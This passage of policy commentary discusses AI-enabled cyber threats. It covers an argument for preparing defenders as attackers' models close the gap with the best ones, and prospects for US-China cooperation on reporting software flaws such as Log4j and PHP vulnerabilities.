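In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues for moving beyond a debate about denying attackers the best models. An official who took that advice would spend less effort on preserving the gap between attackers' models and the best ones, and more on preparing defenders for when it closes.

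Rivals sometimes cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers but jointly announced their discoveries in cryptography. Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, which lets CAISI examine them on its own servers, something no Chinese agency can do with a closed American model. An Alibaba engineer's report of the Log4j flaw helped users in both countries, but China's industry ministry later punished Alibaba.

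Chinese rules still let researchers report a flaw to a product's foreign maker, which leaves room for cooperation on shared software. A flaw in PHP exposes websites in both China and the United States, and both governments gain when its maintainers hear of it quickly. Both governments also have intelligence agencies that would like to keep some flaws secret, so they can more easily agree on warnings about software they both depend on than on a promise to disclose every flaw.
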